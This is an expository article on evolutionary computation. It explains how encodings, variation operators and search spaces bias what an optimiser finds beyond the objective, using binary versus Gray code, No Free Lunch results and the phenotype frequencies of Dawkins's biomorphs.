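# How encodings, mutation operators and search spaces act as hidden specifications in evolutionary computation

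## How an evolutionary search is set up, and what is written besides the objective

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that solve problems by generating candidate solutions, scoring them, and breeding new candidates from the better ones. Engineers and scientists use it for problems that no formula solves directly, such as designing university timetables, crew schedules, aerodynamic shapes, electronic circuits and short computer programs. Three groups developed the idea separately in the 1960s, two in the United States and one in Germany. Their successors began to treat it as one field only in the early 1990s. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, joined the field at about the same time.

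Every evolutionary search needs a written rule that scores candidates, called the objective or fitness function. Most users think of it as the place where they state what they want. But they also have to choose a format for storing candidates and rules for altering them, and these choices limit which candidates can exist. Any of these choices can impose a hidden specification, which is a requirement or preference that is not in the objective. Experiments that hold the objective fixed and vary the other choices can show how much of what an optimiser finds comes from hidden specifications and how much from the objective.

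### The loop

A run begins with a population of random candidates, and the program scores each of them. The program then selects some candidates as parents, favouring high scores, makes offspring from them, scores the offspring, and replaces some of the old population with some of the new. It repeats these steps until time runs out or it finds a good enough candidate. Eiben and Schoenauer, in the 2005 survey *Evolutionary Computing*, give this scheme for every branch of the field and say that the branches differ only in technical details.

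Variation operators are the rules that make offspring. Mutation changes one parent at random, and crossover recombines parts of two. Selection usually works by tournament, in which the program draws a handful of candidates at random and takes the best, so a mediocre candidate still has some chance of leaving offspring. The objective enters the cycle only when candidates compete to become parents or to stay in the population, so it can only rank candidates that the starting population and the operators have supplied.

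*Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this division with a search for an expression that matches the curve x² + x + 1. The candidates combine addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with the variable x and random constants between −5 and 5. The objective adds up the errors at 21 values of x, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so a total of zero is a perfect fit. Suppose the random population contains x + 1 and x·x + 1. The expression x + 1 misses the target by x² at each point, for a total error of 7.7, while x·x + 1 has a total error of 11. If crossover replaces one x in the product x·x with the whole of x + 1, the offspring is x·(x + 1) + 1, which equals the target.

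Those two expressions were likely parents because of their scores. But the scores did not affect the swap itself, which could only work because somebody had put multiplication on the list.

### Genotype, phenotype and the score that comes back

In the curve example, the operators alter an expression and the objective scores that same expression. Often, though, the operators alter a genotype, which is the stored form of a candidate, such as a string of bits. The objective then scores the phenotype, which is the thing the genotype stands for, such as a route, a shape or a circuit. The encoding is the rule that turns each genotype into a phenotype. The search space is all the candidates that the encoding can express.

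A travelling salesman must find the shortest round trip through five cities. If direction and starting point do not matter, there are 12 possible trips. *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes* (Klemm, Mehta and Stadler, 2018) describes two common ways to encode a trip. A genotype can list the cities in order, which gives 120 valid lists, with each trip appearing ten times. A genotype can instead hold one bit for each pair of cities, set to 1 if the trip joins them directly and 0 otherwise. Five cities make ten pairs and therefore 1,024 strings, of which only 12 are round trips. The objective, the length of the trip, is the same in both setups.

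Neighbours are candidates that one application of a variation operator can turn into each other, and the setups differ in whether a valid trip's neighbours are also valid. Swapping two cities in a list always produces another valid list, but flipping one bit in a valid string never produces a trip, because a trip through five cities uses exactly five roads and the flip leaves four or six. If the setup gives every invalid string the worst possible score, each trip longer than the shortest is a local optimum, meaning a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours but is not the best overall. A search that flips one bit at a time and never accepts a lower score will stop at the first trip it finds, however long.

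This depends on the mutation operator as well as the encoding. A mutation that flips four bits at once, taking two roads out and putting two in, can turn one trip into another. Shastri and Frachtenberg (2021), in *An analysis of the locality of binary representations*, make the general point that the mutation operator and the encoding together determine how much the phenotype changes, so it makes little sense to judge either by itself.

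If g is the encoding, f the objective and x a genotype, then the score of x is f(g(x)), because x is decoded before it is scored. Rothlauf's *On the Locality of Representations* splits an optimisation problem into the same two maps. The search works on x and receives only the value of f(g(x)), with no separate access to f. Replacing g therefore gives the algorithm a different function over genotypes, possibly with different peaks, even when the user leaves f unchanged.

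### What the textbooks say about the objective

Introductions to the field give the objective a much larger role than this would suggest. Eiben and Schoenauer write that the fitness function "very often is the only information about the problem in the algorithm". In genetic programming the same idea takes the form of a checklist. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, ask the user to complete five preparatory steps before a run:

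1. choose the terminals, meaning the inputs and constants that programs may use;
2. choose the functions that may combine them;
3. write the fitness measure;
4. set the parameters of the run, such as population size;
5. decide when the run stops and which candidate counts as its result.

They say the fitness measure "specifies what needs to be done", while the terminals and functions define the search space. A user can list transistors, capacitors and resistors as ingredients and use the same list for an amplifier or a filter. The fitness measure specifies which one the system should build. Poli and colleagues, including Koza, call the measure the "primary (and often sole) mechanism" for stating a problem's requirements.

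Klemm and colleagues start from the observation that "fitness functions alone do not determine the performances of local search algorithms", which move from one candidate solution to a neighbouring one. They name two other ingredients, the encoding and the "move set", their term for the rule that determines which candidates are neighbours. They treat the encoding and the move set as largely independent.

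These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Koza and Poli describe how a user says what is wanted, while Klemm and colleagues describe how well a search performs. Both could be right if the setup affected only speed and every reasonable search eventually reached the same answer. The stronger claim that the objective alone determines what an optimiser finds needs testing. A ranking of candidates does not establish this, because a run returns only the best candidate found in that run, which may rank well below the top. The claim also requires an objective to be an efficient "search driver", an assumption that Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly describe in *Behavioral Program Synthesis* as common to this whole class of methods.

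The introductions give some reasons for doubt. Koza and Poli say that the user communicates the problem through all five steps, and that for a robot meant to mop a floor, the user must tell the system what the robot can do. Poli and colleagues warn that adding or removing a few functions can introduce "important unintended biases". Even their safe version of division has a side effect. Because it returns 1 whenever the divisor is 0, x divided by x always equals 1, which gives every run an easy way to make that constant. Eiben and Schoenauer remark that in design and art, a fixed set of parameters steers the search towards regions with little diversity.

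### Four ways a setup can specify a result

The setup of an evolutionary search can exclude a solution from the search space, make it unreachable from the starting point, make it unlikely to arise through random variation, or favor some solutions over others with the same score.

Leaving a solution out is the most direct of these. With the four arithmetic operations, x, and the constants 0, 1 and 2, no expression equals the exponential function, so a run can at best approximate it. In the curve example, if multiplication and division are removed from the list, every expression is a straight line. The best line under the same objective is x + 1.25, with a total error of 5.75. A perfect optimiser would return that line, even though the objective doesn't require a line.

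A search may also be unable to reach a solution that is in the space. Klemm and colleagues give a small example with three candidates, r, s and t, in a row, where a lower score is better. Suppose their scores are 2, 3 and 1. A search that starts at r and never accepts a higher score stays there, because it can reach t only through s. One remedy is to change the encoding so that the search stores a pair of candidates, alters one member at a time, and scores the pair by its better member. The search can then move from (r, r) to (r, s), which still scores 2, and from there to (r, t), which scores 1. Klemm and colleagues prove that this construction removes every trap of this kind, but the space grows from three candidates to nine pairs, and the path to a solution may still be long.

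Selection in many evolutionary algorithms sometimes keeps a worse candidate. Eiben and Schoenauer want some large mutations for the theoretical reason that they let the search get from any point to any other, but they add that too many turn the algorithm into a random walk. With a finite budget, the search may never find a solution that it could reach in principle.

The rarity of a phenotype also acts as a specification, though a softer one, because selection cannot favour a phenotype that no genotype in the population has yet produced. A phenotype's frequency is the share of all genotypes that produce it. Bias towards some phenotypes can begin with the first random population. In the "Grow" method, which Poli and colleagues describe, the program builds each expression piece by piece, and at each step the probability of picking a terminal equals the terminals' share of the combined list of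 functions and terminals. With four functions and two terminals, a third of the initial expressions consist of a single terminal. Adding 14 more input variables, which are also terminals, raises that share to four fifths.

Crossover is also biased. Most of the nodes in a typical program tree are leaves, so choosing crossover points uniformly at random would often swap one leaf for another. Koza's widely used correction picks functions 90% of the time, a sensible rule that is not part of any objective.

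Klemm and colleagues recall that they had earlier proposed giving good solutions more genotypes than bad ones to make the search more efficient, although such an encoding has to depend on the objective. Redundancy by itself seems to do little. In *Population Sizing for the Redundant Trivial Voting Mapping*, Rothlauf studied an encoding that stores each binary trait several times and takes a vote among the copies. A genetic algorithm performed the same as before when the redundancy was uniform. Its performance depended on whether the encoding changed the initial supply of good partial solutions.

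Two different programs can also tie on the objective. In the curve example, x·(x + 1) + 1 has an error of zero. Adding the product of the 21 terms (x − p), where p runs through the 21 test points, leaves the error at zero, because one of the terms is zero at each test point. At x = 2, however, the short expression gives 7 and the long one gives more than 700,000. A run would almost certainly return something like the short one, since small starting trees and a limit on program size make the long one hard to find. Koza and Poli list the size limit among the "administrative" steps, but here it helps the user a great deal, so hidden specifications are not faults by definition.

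### Language bias and search bias

Genetic programming researchers had names for much of this by the mid-1990s. Whigham (1996), in *Search Bias, Language Bias, and Genetic Programming*, uses "language bias" for the form of the structures a system may create and "search bias" for how it creates new ones. Leaving a solution out of the space is language bias, while making it unreachable or rare is mostly search bias. Either kind can decide between solutions that score equally.

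In machine learning, "bias" is a neutral term for anything other than the data that makes a learner favour some answers over others. According to *How to Shift Bias* (1996), a strong bias makes the search smaller and the learner less sensitive to noise, but it may also give the learner a wrong picture of what it is meant to learn.

Whigham's two kinds of bias are easier to separate on paper than in a working system. In *Grammatically-based Genetic Programming*, Whigham used a grammar, a set of rules for building legal programs, to fix the form of the initial programs and to direct crossover and mutation. He valued the grammar as a clear statement of bias. But the same grammar then sets both biases, so a user who adds a rule to widen the language may also change which programs are common. Dick and Whigham (2022), in *Initialisation and Grammar Design in Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Computation*,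 discuss grammatical evolution, in which a separate genotype determines how the grammar's rules are applied. They warn that a carelessly designed grammar can impede the search and that the method of creating the first population also matters.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2020) argue in *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* that every representation biases optimisation in some way. Shastri and Frachtenberg note that, on one reading of the no-free-lunch theorems, no single representation has the advantage on all problems. Gaier and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, an encoding can express anything, which leaves a vast space to search. At the other, it can express only the best solution, which makes it easy to search but useless for finding any other. In that second case the objective no longer affects the result, because whoever wrote the encoding has already chosen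 it.

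## The same numbers in binary and Gray code

The solutions to many optimisation problems are numbers, such as the width of a beam. The classic genetic algorithm stores every candidate as a string of bits, so its user has to choose a code that turns bits into whole numbers. The two usual choices, standard binary and Gray code, represent the same numbers and give each number exactly one string. The search space and the objective are the same under both, and the codes differ only in which numbers are neighbours, meaning one bit flip apart.

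### Two codes for the numbers 0 to 7

In standard binary, the bits of a three-bit string are worth 4, 2 and 1, so 101 stands for 5. Adding 1 to a number can change many bits. For example, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, which differ in all three positions. Researchers call such a gap between consecutive numbers a Hamming cliff, after the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. The gap can be larger in longer strings, and with ten bits, 511 and 512 differ in all ten positions.

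A Gray code removes the cliffs by ordering the strings so that consecutive numbers always differ in one bit. The most common of many such orderings is the reflected Gray code, which starts from the one-bit list 0, 1. To add a bit, we write the list with a 0 in front of each string, then write the list again in reverse order with a 1 in front of each string. This gives 00, 01, 11, 10 for two bits and the eight strings below for three.

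| Number x | Binary | Gray code | Hill: −(x − 4)² | Rearranged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | −16 | −16 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 | −9 | −9 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 0 | −9 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 | −1 | −4 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 | −9 | −1 |

Suppose the objective is −(x − 4)², a smooth hill with its top at 4. A simple search looks at the three strings one flip away, moves to the best of them if that improves the score, and otherwise stops. In binary, 3 is a false peak. It scores −1, while its neighbours 2, 1 and 7 score −4, −9 and −9. The best number, 4, is next to 3 on the number line but three flips away. A search that starts at 2 moves to 3 and stops. From 1 or 7, moves to 3 and 5 tie for best, and 5 leads to 4. If the search splits ties evenly, on average 3 of the 8 starts end on the false peak.

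In Gray code, the search reaches 4 from every starting number. Any other number has a neighbour on the number line that is closer to 4, and that neighbour is one bit flip away, so the search cannot stop before it gets there.

The last column of the table holds the same eight scores in a different order, which gives Gray code a false peak at 2. The number 2 scores −1, and its Gray code neighbours 1, 3 and 5 score −9, −4 and −4. Searches that start at 2 or 3 end at 2. Binary has no false peak, because 2 (010) is one flip from the best number, 6 (110). In the reflected Gray code, every flip changes whether the number is even or odd, so 2 and 6 cannot be neighbours.

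The rearranged scores give each string the same score in binary that it has on the hill in Gray code. For example, the string 110 stands for 6 in binary and 4 in Gray code, but it scores 0 in both setups. Since a search receives only f(g(x)), the score of the decoded string, it behaves identically in both.

### A bias that belongs to neither part

Caruana and Schaffer (1988), in *Representation and Hidden Bias*, reported experiments in which Gray code was generally better than binary for optimising functions with a genetic algorithm. They described the Hamming cliff as an instance of a "hidden bias" that comes from combining a search method with a representation, not from either alone. For example, binary would have no Hamming cliff if mutation added 1 to the decoded number or subtracted 1 from it.

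Caruana and Schaffer used five test functions that De Jong assembled in 1975. The algorithm had to minimise each function, so lower figures are better. More than three decades after their experiment, Shastri and Frachtenberg rebuilt it without access to the original program. They averaged 3,000 runs per function, compared with five in the original.

| Function | Total bits | Binary, 1988 | Gray, 1988 | Binary, 2021 | Gray, 2021 |
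|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 30 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 2.49 | 2.03 |
| Rosenbrock's saddle | 24 | 25.16 | 13.18 | 32.56 | 22.31 |
| Step function | 50 | −27.78 | −27.16 | −26.48 | −25.10 |
| Quadratic with noise | 240 | 24.28 | 21.77 | 41.46 | 32.32 |
| Shekel's foxholes | 34 | 30.78 | 20.68 | 56.71 | 35.86 |

Gray code did better on four functions, by a wide margin on the saddle and the foxholes, and binary did slightly better on the step function. The later figures are all worse than the earlier ones, probably because of differences in implementation and the noise in five runs, but the same code did better on each function both times. Each figure is the average score of all the candidates the algorithm tried. The figures show that the algorithm wasted less effort on poor candidates with Gray code, but not whether the two codes led to different final answers.

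In *Real Representations*, Surry and Radcliffe (1996) ran one algorithm with each encoding on a function of two variables and plotted every point it sampled in a typical run. The function's best point lies at the centre of concentric rings of lower peaks. The function looks the same in every direction from that point, so the objective favours none. With binary encoding, the roughly 9,000 samples fell into stripes and left much of the area unsampled. With Gray code, the samples covered more of the area but still formed a visible pattern. Two encodings that they had designed for continuous quantities covered it better still, and one of these removed the preference for directions parallel to the axes.

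Genetic algorithms use crossover as well as mutation, and Gray code suits crossover less well. In *Using Multiple Representations to Improve Inductive Bias*, Caruana, Schaffer and Eshelman (1989) traced the advantage of Gray code to mutation, and their analysis suggested that crossover should work better in binary. They therefore built a genetic algorithm that mutated candidates in Gray code and crossed them in binary. It outperformed versions that used either code alone.

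Shastri and Frachtenberg cite an experiment by Rothlauf in which binary could beat Gray code when crossover was the only operator. The three-bit strings suggest why. In binary, the last two bits 01 always mean "one more than a multiple of four", so an offspring that inherits them from one parent and its first bit from the other is either 1 or 5. In Gray code, the same two bits give 1 after a 0 and 6 after a 1, so the meaning of an inherited piece depends on what crossover attaches it to.

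### The theorem over all encodings

Caruana and Schaffer accepted that neither code has an advantage on an arbitrary problem, but they expected Gray code to do better on many common functions because nearby inputs to those functions tend to have similar scores. Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, proved more generally that all searches that never revisit a point perform the same when averaged over all encodings of a space.

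In the theorem, a search is a rule that picks the next string from the strings it has already tried and their scores. It never tries a string twice, and it continues until it has tried them all. If it uses random numbers, the theorem fixes the seed, so that the same scores always lead to the same choices. Performance can be any measure that depends only on the sequence of scores, such as the number of tries before the best candidate appears. The proof is easiest to follow when each candidate has exactly one string:

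1. Search A picks its first string before it has any scores. The encoding determines which candidate that string stands for. The candidate's score then determines the second string, and so on, so each encoding makes A visit the candidates in one particular order.
2. Two different encodings cannot produce the same order. If they did, A would receive the same scores both times and so try the same strings in the same sequence. Every string would then stand for the same candidate under both encodings, which means they would be one encoding.
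3. With N candidates there are N! encodings and N! possible orders. Since no order comes up twice, A produces every order exactly once.
4. Any other search, B, also produces every order exactly once. To make B follow an order that A produced, let the first string B tries stand for the first candidate in that order, the second string for the second candidate, and so on.
5. Over all encodings, A and B therefore generate the same collection of score sequences, and any measure of that collection comes out equal.

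The numbers 0 to 7 can be assigned to the eight three-bit strings in 40,320 ways. If one number is best, a search that never repeats a string finds it on the first try in an eighth of these encodings, on the second try in another eighth, and so on. Every such search therefore needs 4.5 tries on average across all the encodings, including one that goes through the strings in order from 000 to 111.

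The No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready put forward in the same year, follows by relabelling. Shuffling which string stands for which candidate is equivalent, for the search, to keeping the encoding and shuffling which candidate gets which score. In the worked example, the hill in Gray code became the rearranged scores in binary in this way. No non-repeating search therefore beats any other on average over all possible objectives. Radcliffe and Surry concluded that nobody can call binary or Gray code superior "without reference to a particular problem domain".

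Binary and Gray code perform equally over a surprisingly small set of objectives. Whitley (2004) showed in *New Insights about No Free Lunch* that repeatedly reading Gray strings as binary soon restores the original order of scores. For three bits, the step that turned the hill into the rearranged scores produces two more orders and then the original hill. The two codes tie exactly over those four objectives because they give any search the same four problems in a different sequence.

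The choice of encoding still matters. The 40,320 encodings can produce very different searches on a single objective, and the theorem concerns only their average. But an encoding can help only by fitting the objectives people use it on.

Real problems may well have enough in common for one encoding to fit many of them. Igel and Toussaint (2003) show in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold* that the No Free Lunch result applies to a set of objectives if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that whenever it contains an objective, it also contains every objective with the same scores in a different order. The eight hills −(x − a)², with a from 0 to 7, do not form such a set, because shuffling the scores of a smooth hill usually gives something jagged. Gray code leads to the top of all eight, while binary has false peaks when the top is at 3 or 4.

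The theorem also excludes most searches used in practice. They revisit points, partly because checking every new candidate against all earlier ones takes time. Radcliffe and Surry point out that a change that reduced these repeats could, in principle, improve an algorithm across all problems. The theorem doesn't cover the simple search in the worked example either, since that search stops at the first peak. The searches it does cover would, given unlimited time, try every candidate and find the best one under the objective, so the encoding affects only how soon they find it.

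### Why Gray code helps on ordinary problems

Gray code has no advantage across all objectives taken together, so its good results on De Jong's functions need an explanation. It may create fewer false peaks, or fewer false minima when the search looks for the lowest score. In *Representation, Search and Genetic Algorithms*, Whitley and Rana (1997) proved that Gray code produces fewer minima on average for problems of bounded complexity, meaning those with a limited number of minima to begin with.

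Whitley's 2004 lecture includes a count of minima for all 40,320 objectives that assign eight different scores to the numbers 0 to 7. The table groups these objectives by how many minima they have on the number line, with 7 and 0 counted as adjacent, and gives each group's average number of minima when neighbors are one bit flip apart.

| Minima on the number line | Objectives | Average in Gray code | Average in binary |
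|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 14,592 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 23,040 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 2,176 | 3.65 | 1.35 |

Both codes have 80,640 minima in total, or two per objective, as the theorem requires. Gray code has fewer when the objective is simple, and binary has far fewer when the scores alternate between high and low along the whole number line. *Examining the Role of Local Optima and Schema Processing in Genetic Search* (Rana, 1999) explains why Gray code has fewer on simple objectives. In Gray code, the two numbers next to x on the number line are always among its neighbours, so x can be a minimum only if it is already one on the number line. Gray code can therefore remove minima but never add any, whereas binary can do both.

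Rana also calculated how often a candidate is a local optimum across all encodings. Suppose there are N candidates with different scores, each with k neighbours. The candidate ranked i-th is a local optimum when all its neighbours are among the N − i candidates ranked below it. This happens in a fraction C(N − i, k) / C(N − 1, k) of encodings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten-bit strings, N is 1,024 and k is 10. The second-best candidate is then a local optimum under 99% of encodings, and each of the best 60 is one under more than half. A candidate in the bottom half almost never is. The objective therefore largely determines which candidates can trap a search, and most of these are near the top of the ranking.

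An encoding can still remove a particular trap, so some algorithms change codes during a run. In *Properties of Gray and Binary Representations*, Rowe, Whitley, Barbulescu and colleagues (2004) studied shifting, which moves a search from one Gray code to another with different neighbours. Shifting improved a local search and one of the best genetic algorithms of the time.

Having fewer false peaks, or local optima, need not improve a search's results. Chakraborty and Janikow (2003), in *An analysis of Gray versus binary encoding in genetic search*, used a Markov model, which calculates the probability of each next state of a search from its current state. They found little difference between the codes over all possible functions. Gray code did not necessarily perform better even on the functions for which it has fewer local optima, which weakens the explanation based on false peaks. *Binary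 and Gray Encoding in Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm, Genetic Algorithm, and Stochastic Hillclimbing* (2003) reports the same result for three kinds of search, including a randomised form of hill climbing, where false peaks should matter most.

Rothlauf had offered another explanation, that binary has low locality, meaning that small changes to the string often cause large changes to the number. Shastri and Frachtenberg tested this by calculating how much flipping one random bit changes the number on average. In binary with ℓ bits, the flips change the number by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(ℓ−1), for an average of (2^ℓ − 1)/ℓ. Using Harper's 1964 result, they proved that no one-to-one code can have a lower average. The reflected Gray code has the same average.

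With three bits, flipping the first bit in binary always changes the number by 4. In Gray code, the same flip can change 3 to 4, but it can also change 0 to 7. These large and small changes offset each other, so the average change over all single-bit flips is 7/3 in both codes. No Gray code has better locality than binary by this measure, and some have worse.

Shastri and Frachtenberg repeated an experiment of Rothlauf's with five-bit numbers to see whether locality mattered in practice. The score of a number x is 31 − |x − a|, so the best number is a. The search method, simulated annealing, flips one bit at a time and sometimes accepts a worse score, but less often as the run goes on. With a = 31, binary and the reflected Gray code performed equally well. With a = 15, about 40% of the binary runs got stuck at 16, which is five flips from 15, while the Gray runs reached the target. They also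 built a Gray code with deliberately poor locality, in which flipping one bit changes the number by 8.35 on average, compared with 6.2 in binary. Runs with this code also reached both targets every time, and its results on De Jong's functions were almost identical to those of the reflected Gray code.

This is strong evidence against average locality as the explanation. It fits better with Caruana and Schaffer's original account, since both Gray codes keep consecutive numbers one flip apart and binary does not. Near the top of a smooth hill, a search needs one small step in the right direction to be available, and it loses little if other flips make large jumps. But cliffs do not fully explain the difference, because with a = 29 binary has three local peaks and the annealing runs still found the best number every time. The harm a false peak does also depends on how easily a search can leave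 it. Shastri and Frachtenberg regard a full account of the difference between the codes as an open question.

Changing the mutation operator alters the result again. In another of their experiments, each bit flipped independently with probability 0.2, and an offspring replaced its parent only if it scored higher. With a = 31, binary took 17.5 generations on average and the reflected Gray code took 23.8. Binary was faster because every flip from 0 to 1 brings a binary number closer to 31, so the flips can come in any order. With a = 15, binary took 103.6 generations on average and Gray code took 21.3, even though the averages exclude runs that failed to finish within 1,000 generations.

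Since any number of bits can flip at once, every binary run would eventually reach 15. But a run at 16 has to flip all five bits together, which happens about once in 3,000 generations, and only 65.9% of the runs had succeeded after 2,000 generations. The wait grows quickly with the length of the string. With ten bits and a mutation rate of one in ten, getting from 512 to 511 would take ten billion generations on average, while trying every number in turn would take at most 1,024 tries.

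## Common shapes that beat fitter ones in Dawkins's biomorphs

Binary and Gray code give every number one string, so a random string is equally likely to represent any number. Many other encodings map thousands of times more genotypes to some phenotypes than to others. Random variation then produces the common phenotypes much more often, and a search may settle on one before trying a better but rarer one. A clear demonstration comes from a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to show how powerful selection is.

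### Nine whole numbers and a drawing

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins imagined a monkey typing at random, trying to produce a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 keys, it would succeed about once in 10^40 attempts. If every correct character stays in place, the monkey needs about 27 keystrokes per character, or roughly 750 in all. A search that keeps each small improvement can find things that chance alone would almost never find.

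Dawkins's biomorphs are branching stick figures that can look like trees or insects. He bred them by choosing which drawing would have offspring, so his choices replaced a written objective. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) notes that every biomorph genotype gives a well-defined drawing, and that all drawings are viable until somebody outside the program decides which are fit.

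A biomorph's genotype is a list of nine whole numbers, called genes. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, set out how the program turns them into a drawing:

1. The first eight genes set the directions and lengths of eight arrows. Two arrows are vertical and the other six form three mirror-image pairs, so every biomorph has matching left and right halves.
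2. The program draws a vertical line along one of the arrows. It draws two branches from the end of that line, two more from the end of each branch, and so on. The ninth gene sets the number of rounds.

When the ninth gene is 1, the biomorph is a single line. At 2 it can be a Y, and at 8 it has 255 lines, many of which may overlap. Mutation raises or lowers one of the nine genes by 1, so a genotype has 18 possible mutations. The encoding is a simple imitation of biological development. Engineers have also used developmental encodings for robots.

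### How many genotypes draw each shape

Martin and colleagues let the first eight genes run from −3 to 3 and the ninth from 1 to 8. This gives 7^8 × 8 = 46,118,408 genotypes, and they drew every one. They scaled each drawing to fit a grid of 30 by 30 squares and treated two drawings as the same phenotype if they filled the same squares.

The genotypes produced about 9.8 million phenotypes, an average of nearly five genotypes per phenotype. But about 9 million of the phenotypes had only two genotypes each, and only about 400,000 had more than ten. Phenotype frequency, each phenotype's share of all genotypes, varied by more than six orders of magnitude.

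Most of this variation comes from genes that have no effect. To draw a Y, the program uses the ninth gene and three of the others. The remaining five genes can take any of their seven values, so 7^5 = 16,807 genotypes draw the same Y. Reversing the signs of the genes that set the arrows' sideways directions swaps the left and right halves of the drawing. Because the drawing is symmetrical, it looks the same after the swap, which doubles the total to 33,614. A drawing with five or more rounds uses all eight arrow genes, and usually the only other genotype that draws it is the mirror-image one.

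| Ninth gene | Lines drawn | Arrow genes in use | Genotypes per drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,647,086 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 33,614 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 686 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 to 8 | 31 to 255 | 8 | 2 |

These counts come from a simplified model that treats every change to a line as a new drawing. On the grid, some shapes have even more genotypes. For example, one eighth of all genotypes have a ninth gene of 1, and all of them produce either a vertical line or a dot.

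The unused genes are only part of the explanation. When Martin and colleagues fixed the ninth gene at 8, so that every drawing used all the arrow genes, simple shapes still had more genotypes than complex ones. For example, a vertical line only requires the sideways genes to be zero, and overlapping lines of many different lengths produce the same picture.

They then let a population of 2,000 biomorphs evolve without selection. One common shape appeared in about seven individuals per generation. A shape of medium frequency appeared about once every 28 generations, and a rare one twice in 100,000 generations.

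### Two better shapes, one of them rare

The comparison of binary and Gray code held the objective fixed and changed the encoding. Martin and colleagues instead kept Dawkins's encoding and changed how strongly the objective favoured one shape over another.

The starting shape had a fitness of 1. Two target shapes had higher fitnesses, 1 + s₁ for a common shape and 1 + s₂ for a rare one, with s₂ always larger than s₁. Every other shape had a fitness of 0. The common shape has about 690 genotypes and the rare one about 42, a ratio of about 16. A random mutation of the starting shape produces the common shape with probability 9.7×10⁻³ and the rare one with probability 1.9×10⁻⁴, a ratio of about 51. The second ratio is larger because it depends on which genotypes neighbour those of the starting shape.

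Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each pair of fitness values, using 500 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.0001 per gene. They recorded which target shape first spread to more than 70% of the population. It was usually the common shape, and the rare shape's chance of spreading first stayed low at all the fitness values they tried.

The common shape usually takes over before the rare one has appeared even once. A population of 500 with nine genes each has about 0.45 mutations per generation, so the common shape appears about once in 230 generations and the rare shape about once in 11,700. A new shape usually dies out by chance while only one or two individuals carry it. With an advantage of 2%, a single copy has about a 4% chance of taking over, so the common shape needs about 25 appearances on average, or 5,800 generations, to take over. With an advantage of 10%, it takes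 over sooner, and the rare shape appears before then in only about one run in ten.

The rare shape's fitness doesn't affect this wait, because its first appearance depends on the genotypes already in the population and the mutations they undergo. Martin and colleagues point out that even infinite fitness would not make it appear sooner. Once the common shape has taken over, it is a local optimum, because the population can reach the rare shape only by going back through the less fit starting shape, which strong selection makes very unlikely.

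In this experiment, there would be two peaks whichever shape won, so counting them would not show which one did. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, argue more generally that such measures of a landscape's structure do not reliably show whether a population can reach the high peaks. They propose a measure based on where populations end up.

### The odds rule

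Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus published a simple rule for such contests in 2001. Suppose a population of N individuals can change to shape A or shape B. Mutation produces A and B at rates u_A and u_B per individual, and their fitness advantages are s_A and s_B.

1. Shape A arises N·u_A times per generation.
2. A single copy takes over with a probability of about 2s_A, an approximation that J. B. S. Haldane derived in 1927 for small advantages.
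3. Successful copies of A therefore arise at a rate of N·u_A·2s_A, and those of B at N·u_B·2s_B.
4. The odds that A takes over before B are the ratio of these rates, (u_A/u_B) × (s_A/s_B).

The population size and the factor of 2 cancel. Stoltzfus (2018) points out in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* that doubling the mutation rate to a variant changes its odds exactly as much as doubling its chance of taking over. The rule makes precise the claim that an encoding shapes a result as much as the objective does, since a 51-fold bias in what mutation supplies offsets a 51-fold difference in advantage.

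Stoltzfus tested the rule with two variants, one with twice the advantage of the other. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the results followed the rule closely as he lowered the fitter variant's mutation rate to as little as a thousandth of the other's. Results in larger populations departed from the rule, but mutation bias still mattered. He also made selection up to 200 times stronger for both variants together, and the odds did not change. Mutation bias can therefore affect the outcome even when selection is strong.

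### Where the simulations depart from the rule

By the odds rule, the rare biomorph needs about 51 times the common one's advantage to have an even chance. This figure applies only when both advantages are small. If the common shape's advantage is 2%, the rare shape would need an advantage of 102%, and Haldane's approximation would put its probability of taking over above 1. Under a formula that keeps the probability below 1, even a rare shape that was certain to take over on its first appearance would win only a third of the time. Even odds are possible only when the common shape's advantage is below about 1%.

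Fitness mattered less in the biomorph simulations than in Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's original calculations. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, trace the difference to the calculations' assumption that new shapes arrive at a steady rate. When mutations are rare, most of a population shares one genotype for a long time. At least four fifths of the genotypes that produce the starting biomorph have no mutation that leads to the common shape, and at most about one in 290 has a mutation that leads to the rare one. A shape may therefore be absent for many generations and then appear repeatedly once the population has drifted to a genotype one mutation away from it.

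They estimate how many times the shape appears in such a burst by dividing the time a population spends on one genotype by the average wait for any particular mutation. For the biomorph experiment this gives about 80 appearances, assuming that a third of mutations leave the drawing unchanged. The chance that the shape takes over by the end of the burst is about 1/(1 + 1/(pM)), where M is the number of appearances and p is the chance that a single copy takes over.

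A single copy of a shape with a 2% advantage has a 4% chance of taking over, compared with 63% for a shape with a 50% advantage, which makes the fitter shape 16 times as likely to succeed. With a burst of 80 copies, the chances are 76% and 98%, so the fitter shape is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed. The result then depends mainly on which shape's burst comes first, which the encoding largely determines.

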